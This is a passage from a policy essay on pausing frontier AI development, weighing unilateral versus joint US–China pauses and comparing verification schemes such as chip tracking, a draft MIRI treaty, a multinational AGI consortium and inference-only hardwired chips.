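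This supports the first claim, at least for voluntary restraint. One company's delay did not make the others stop, and Zuckerberg seems unlikely to join a pact. But none of these releases was a response to Anthropic's delay of pretraining, and they don't show that anyone took less care over safety because of it. Anthropic disclosed the delay only in late October, well after developers had trained most of the models. Anthropic also released two models itself on 9 November, so the releases don't separate the careful companies from the rest.

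Some restraint did spread. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within days, though OpenAI's eventual terms were narrower. OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice in 2026, after incidents of its own. Competitors seem willing to copy a practice that puts them at a slight disadvantage, roughly as Amodei's Race to the Top predicts, but it would be optimistic to expect them to do so if they would lose their competitive position.

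The second claim depends heavily on the length of the pause. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep their speed, a six-week American pause would use up about a quarter of it, and a six-month pause would use up all of it. A ten-year pause makes sense only if China takes part.

### Washington and Beijing

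In June, Ferguson (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* of two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He saw little sign of an agreement between the superpowers to control AI. The two governments have talked more since then, but neither has offered to slow down.

President Trump dismissed Amodei's call for pacing in September, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", Freedom Bunker reports. His administration had already titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred word for AI. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

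Chinese policy is similarly mixed. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030, which suggests it does not plan to abandon the technology. It has also proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation, and an official safety framework lists loss of human control among the risks. None of these policies limits how capable Chinese companies may make their models. But widespread use of AI does not require AGI, so a government could pursue the adoption target and still agree to stop short of superintelligence.

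In late September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly the same in substance, although the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and China's State Council an "AI" dialogue. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the Shenzhen meeting Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would try to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. The aims he listed did not include a limit on development.

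After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Xi and President Biden made a similar commitment in November 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment is broader, but a military might satisfy it by having a person approve hundreds of machine recommendations an hour. It also would not affect a company's training runs.

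The record therefore gives little reason to expect China to stop if the United States did so alone. It doesn't show whether China would accept a mutual limit, because neither government appears to have proposed one to the other. American officials often assume that China would refuse, but Trump's speeches give Chinese officials at least as much reason to think that Washington would.

### How much of the race is a choice

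Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give up too quickly on the idea of stopping. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, each side always does better by building more weapons. If building would certainly destroy everyone, neither side gains by building, even when its rival is about to do it. With a 50 per cent chance of destruction, each player does best by copying the other, as in the two-developer game above its threshold. She concludes that people who talk of an arms race are assuming an answer to the main question of how dangerous AI is.

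One of her examples is meant to counter the second claim. In it, an opponent puts all its effort into capability and none into safety. Unsafe AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking the world into some mediocre state, and the opponent is somewhat more likely than you are to misuse a victory. If you put all your effort into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero, but your work makes the opponent's AGI half as safe as a completely safe one. In her model, this is still the better choice, because a fairly safe AGI in the opponent's hands is better than an even chance of an unsafe one in yours.

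The result depends on the opponent using your safety research. A developer in a hurry might ignore it, particularly if it slowed training down. Grace admits that such models probably aren't very good and that small changes in the numbers can reverse the advice. But the example shows that a developer who loses the lead can still have some influence over what the leader builds.

Grace also points out that people often choose not to pursue valuable technologies. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have largely avoided cloning humans, without much explicit coordination. These cases refute the idea that economic value makes a technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because militaries did not worry about rivals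 developing strep A vaccines first.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. She imagines cities racing their enemies to drag wooden horses through their own gates, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The other cities' effort is a poor reason to want the biggest horse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that countries might choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

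The Manhattan Project shows that a race can continue after the reason for it is gone. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everybody else stayed.

Carl Shulman, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 model, gave the strongest answer to this kind of argument in the discussion of Sharpe's essay, and it does not depend on racing being wise. He accepts that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building AI that might overthrow them, if they took the risk seriously enough. But each would need far more conviction to do so while the other kept going. Until an agreement holds, an American pause narrows the American lead. Pausing early, when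 it does little good, therefore leaves the leader less time to stop and deal with problems when AGI is close.

He compares this to nuclear weapons. He supports treaties to reduce them, and even unilateral cuts that leave a country able to deter an attack, but he would not want NATO to destroy its whole arsenal and hope for the best. The United States made a unilateral cut of the safer kind in 1969, when President Nixon renounced biological weapons. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme, so the first claim was right about the rival. The cut probably did not make the United States less safe, because the country kept its nuclear weapons. A country that stopped work on AGI might have no comparable deterrent if AGI proved as powerful as Miller expected.

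Another participant, Larks, replied that a pause by one country could turn out well in three ways. The other country might gain a large enough lead to proceed carefully. It might feel less rushed and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the pausing country's models and smuggling in its chips. Shulman thought the first two unlikely and saw some truth in the third, but still expected the other country to catch up.

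The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Shulman's argument against a long pause by the United States alone. Chinese models are close behind, and neither government has indicated that it would pause if the other did. That evidence does not justify using his argument against a delay of a few weeks, which would leave most of the lead intact, or against a joint pause, which he says he would support. Larks suggests a useful test, which is to imagine that China credibly paused first and ask whether that would be good news. An American who thinks it would be should explain why a Chinese reader would not say the same about an American pause.

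Shulman also warns campaigners against intermediate goals that help only slightly if they succeed and do serious harm if the wider effort fails. His warning applies to the halt in the Sanders–Casar bill, which, as its sponsors have described it, would start without waiting for China. Legislators could avoid the problem by making the halt depend on other countries joining. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after 55 countries producing at least 55 per cent of emissions had joined. An American halt on the largest training runs could likewise begin on the day China adopted an equivalent one. Each government would then need a way to check that the other had stopped.

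## Verifying and enforcing a pause across borders

If the American and Chinese governments both wanted a pause, each could check on the other mainly by monitoring computer chips. Ideas cross borders easily, but frontier training takes many thousands of specialised chips running for months. Inspectors would need to know where those chips are, which data centres have enough of them for frontier training, and whether anyone is using them for it. They would also have to watch for research that would let a violator train with fewer chips.

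### Counting chips and checking what they do

New chips are the easiest part of a pause to verify, because so few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). That paper considers a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible today, so inspectors at a few plants could count nearly everything produced. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than ten years to copy this supply chain.

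*The Closing Window* (2026) points out that chips companies have already sold are much harder to track. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that these chips leave a long paper trail, because a business that spends $10 million on computers will declare them to save tax. Tax records should reveal most of the chips in American companies, but they will not reveal chips that a government is hiding or that smugglers sold for cash.

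Inspectors then have to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Electricity bills show that chips are busy but not what they are doing. Traffic between the chips reveals more, because large groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model during training, while a group that serves customers mostly sends out text. Equipment that limits the flow of data between groups would therefore slow training badly and leave most customers unaffected. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, reports experiments in which such limits did separate training from inference.

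A determined government might redesign its training to send less data. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a much higher standard for catching this. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute a model's outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could leave with them. Any one of these would be enough, but the author knew of no prototype that achieved any of them.

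AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments do not need to wait for such tools. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read staff messages and work logs. They would probably catch a company secretly training a model, since hundreds of people would have to hide the work from them. But the inspections would not help with a laboratory the inspectors did not know about.

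### A treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have written a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and exempt smaller runs from both. The cap would make it illegal to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

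Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country demands access to a site it suspects. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its theoretical peak at low precision, 16 of them would need two years to reach the 10^24 cap. But they would reach 10^22, the level at which training requires approval, in about a week, so a small laboratory could easily do such training without anyone noticing.

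Article VII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires owners to switch off any group of chips if inspectors cannot tell what it is doing. The treaty is meant to preserve today's AI services, but the best verification tools do not exist yet. A strict inspector could therefore shut down many of those services in the first year, while a lenient one would have to rely on people stationed in the data centres.

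Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would lead the coalition and could use economic sanctions against countries that stayed out. As a last resort, members could sabotage or destroy AI hardware, even in a country that never signed. The halt could last for decades, until someone can build superintelligence safely. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and presumably decide when that condition had been met. Its members would face the same dispute over what counts as consensus as the signatories of the 2025 statement.

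The draft has some influence among campaigners. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, names it as one of two deals the United States might try to negotiate with China. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that the offer was serious, and resume as slowly as possible if China insisted on racing.

### One lawful developer

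An earlier plan would let advanced AI development continue at a single international laboratory. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only this laboratory be allowed to train models above a threshold. They suggest 10^24 operations, the same as MIRI's cap, although GPT-4's training had probably already used about 20 times that.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would do most of the policing. They already measure what each customer uses, so governments could order them to refuse large runs. This is an easy way to control a startup that rents its chips. But Google trains its models on its own chips and would be policing itself. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore also want governments to check one another's enforcement and keep a directory of AI chips. Their proposal does not require owners to move or give up their existing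 chips.

A country that refused to join or broke the rules would lose access to AI chips, their designs and the machines that make them. This threat would be serious for most countries but weaker for China, which has been under American export controls on advanced chips since 2022. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how to achieve a moratorium politically and the legal details of enforcing it.

The consortium's scientists would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build versions they could prove safe, while everyone else stayed under a moratorium with no end date. They would move to more capable models only after succeeding, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Requiring a safety proof is a clearer exit condition than MIRI's, but Löb's theorem may make such a proof impossible for a system that improves itself.

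### Chips that cannot train

In their October 2026 working paper on a "hardwired pause", Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and their colleagues propose mainly limiting hardware rather than the size of a training run. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Holliday told Nautilus that these chips would restrict operations needed for training, and that manufacturers could configure them to run only approved models. Fithian, Holliday and a Berkeley economist also describe in Mint a chip with one approved model built permanently into its circuits.

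Such chips could be profitable. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, explain that generating text takes little arithmetic and a great deal of memory. A standard AI chip uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity for this work, so a chip with far fewer arithmetic units could still serve customers well. Taalas, a Toronto company, already has a card with a small Meta model fixed in silicon. The company claims that the card generates about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) a second for each user, nearly nine times as many as its fastest rival, but no independent tests had been published, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*.

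The model on that card has 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion and would fill 84 cards at the same density. A fixed model is also hard to repair. If users found that it would help them make a nerve agent, its owner could filter its answers or adjust a small add-on, but would have to replace the chips to retrain the model.

Countries would register existing training-capable chips, check that nobody was training on them and retire them as replacements arrived. Until then, inspectors would have as much trouble telling training from inference as under MIRI's treaty. Fithian thinks this problem is manageable because a cheat trying to go well beyond GPT-6 Astra would have to divert hundreds of thousands of chips for months while pretending they were serving customers. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Some training-capable chips would remain in internationally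 governed "scientific preserves" for openly declared research.

The Mint article relies mainly on self-interest to deter violators. It describes a repeated game in which a country that cheated would gain at first but lose more when the agreement collapsed. This reasoning fails if a government believes that the first superintelligence would let it shut down every rival, since there would then be no later rounds in which to punish it. Holliday puts the length of the pause at "maybe 10 years", and the Mint article says it could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

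### When training gets cheaper

The main weakness of any fixed cap is that training keeps getting cheaper. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *f* each year, then after *t* years a run at the cap is worth

*f*^*t*

times as much as when the cap began. If training becomes three times cheaper each year, a fixed cap allows 27 times as much effective training after three years. At sixfold, it allows 216 times as much.

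The real rate is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed by language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the current rate was about fourfold a year.

| Computation needed falls each year by a factor of | Value of a run at a fixed cap after 3 years | After 10 years | Time until a 10^24 run is worth a 10^26 run today |
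|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 6 times | 360 times | 7.8 years |
| 3 | 27 times | 59,000 times | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 64 times | 1 million times | 3.3 years |
| 6 | 216 times | 60 million times | 2.6 years |

The ten-year figures are probably too high for a real pause, because much of the measured improvement appeared only in large models and researchers need many chips to test new methods. But AI now helps with the research. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that the older estimates still hold, although it does not measure training efficiency.

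MIRI's treaty allows its members to lower the cap. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell to a third each year, they would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^22 operations after three years to keep it equally strict. If it fell to a sixth each year, they would have to lower the cap to about 5 × 10^21, which is below the level where monitoring now begins. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to shrink to about half a chip in the first case and to less than a good gaming computer in the second.

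Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on AI algorithms. If those restrictions held algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, it would take 25 years for a 10^24 FLOP training run to match a 10^26 FLOP run today. So a halt meant to last decades depends at least as much on controlling research as on counting chips.

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their threshold too, but they admit that this may stop working if advanced models become small and cheap. The laboratory they propose might add to the problem, because its scientists might learn to get the same ability from a smaller, more understandable network. Anyone who obtained the method could then apply it to the largest models. The consortium would therefore vet its discoveries before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

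The hardwired pause would remove chips while the remaining ones became more useful. If the computation needed for a training run fell by two-thirds each year, the number of training-capable chips outside the inspectors' control would have to fall at the same rate to stop the danger from growing. A run that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about two after ten years. The Mint article concedes that more efficient algorithms could make cheating easier to hide.

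Growth in hardware has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a five-year pause between two leading powers, during which both keep adding computing power that they are barred from using for frontier training. The added computing power lets a secret violator catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. In this model, halving the cost of monitoring makes cooperation sustainable for just under 32 months, and doubling the cost makes it unsustainable from the start. The hardwired pause would avoid part of this problem, since the new chips would be useless for training.

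### A small hidden project

How much a hidden project matters depends on what the pause is meant to prevent. A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million and use roughly as much electricity as a thousand American homes. At the speed assumed earlier, they would exceed MIRI's cap in 12 days. In a year they could do about 3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than it took to train GPT-4, but this would not advance the frontier. After three years of sixfold improvement each year, though, those thousand chips could do as much as 216,000 can today.

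A very good census might still miss too many chips. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, the missing 200,000 would be more than enough to train another Astra. But most of those would belong to thousands of separate owners, and probably only a government could collect them in secret.

A violator might be able to use a dangerous system that someone has already trained. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once such a system exists, limits on training matter less, and governments have to control who can run it. That is very hard if someone has published the system's weights. *The Closing Window* classes the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse.

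*AI Breakout Time* borrows a measure from nuclear inspection. The 2015 agreement with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. Inspectors calculate this breakout time by dividing the work required by the capacity available. The same calculation works for AI training. If a country expelled inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 12 days, although preparing the run and turning the result into a useful model would take longer.

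But the amount of enrichment needed for a bomb hardly changes, whereas the computation needed to train a given model keeps falling. If an AI agreement began with a breakout time of one year, and training needed only a third as much computation a year later, the breakout time would fall to four months with the same chips. Governments would have to keep removing hardware to prevent this. The hardwired pause would do that by retiring the old chips, while MIRI's treaty would leave many of them in place under guard.

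### Controlling research

FlashAttention, published in 2022, is a way to do a standard calculation in language models while moving less data. It made models faster to train and cheaper to run. MIRI's proposed treaty is meant to restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence and leave useful applications alone, but FlashAttention helped with both. Hospitals and schools would have paid more to use existing models if an official had banned it, but allowing it would have made hidden training runs cheaper.

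Banning publication might not work for long either. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A leak could matter more in AI, because a better training method can be a few lines of code that anyone with chips can use at once, while someone who reads about a bomb still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium.

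Governments would have to monitor researchers to enforce limits on research. The inspectors that AI Frontiers describes would read company messages, which would contain trade secrets and might include complaints about managers or conversations with journalists. An authoritarian government could use the same access to find critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty could expose sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the risk of such rule is greater on the current course.

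The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for ways to verify claims about AI while keeping information confidential. This is easier when monitoring hardware than when monitoring people, because a device that limits traffic between chips can detect training without recording what any researcher says. The hardwired pause would therefore probably need less surveillance of researchers than MIRI's treaty. But the pause would end sooner if researchers remained free to make training more efficient, so countries that wanted it to last for decades would have to accept more intrusion.

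### Power over the enforcer

The consortium would concentrate power the most, because if its scientists succeeded, one laboratory would control the world's only AGI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose sharing the benefits among all members, but members could do little if the people in control refused. They suggest Singapore as a neutral site. A small country would be unlikely to use the laboratory to dominate others, but it would struggle to stop a great power from seizing the laboratory.

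MIRI's treaty would not create an AGI for anyone to seize, so a corrupt enforcer would gain less. But the treaty would still give the United States and China control over rules that every other country had to obey. An Indian company with an excellent safety record could lose its training programme because of a decision India had no vote on. Other countries could join the council, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so it can act quickly.

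With inference-only chips, whoever approves the models could decide what AI everyone uses. A government might approve only models that don't criticise it. The companies with approved models would also face few new competitors for ten years, and the Mint article says regulators would need to stop them from exploiting this.

### Acting on a violation

Inspectors monitoring 2,000 data centres would get about 20 false alarms a year if each centre had a 1 per cent annual chance of causing one. Challenge inspections could settle most of these if governments were willing to demand them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand such inspections since 1997, but none did so in the first 25 years.

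A mistaken accusation could lead to war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, claiming it had weapons of mass destruction, while United Nations inspectors were still asking for more time. No stockpiles were found afterwards. MIRI's proposed treaty would permit military action against AI hardware as a last resort, so member countries would need to agree beforehand on how much evidence would justify it. They would also have to weigh the risk of a mistaken war against the risk of an unrestrained race, in which a country that feared losing might attack a rival's data centres.

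A threat of force would be credible against a small country with a secret data centre, but force against the United States or China would risk nuclear war. The main penalty for either of them would therefore be that the other resumed training. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that mutual restraint works only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. If a violator needs five months for a training run and inspectors take one month to detect it, the other country has four months to respond. If training becomes three times as efficient the following year, the same run takes seven weeks, and the other country has less than three weeks to respond.
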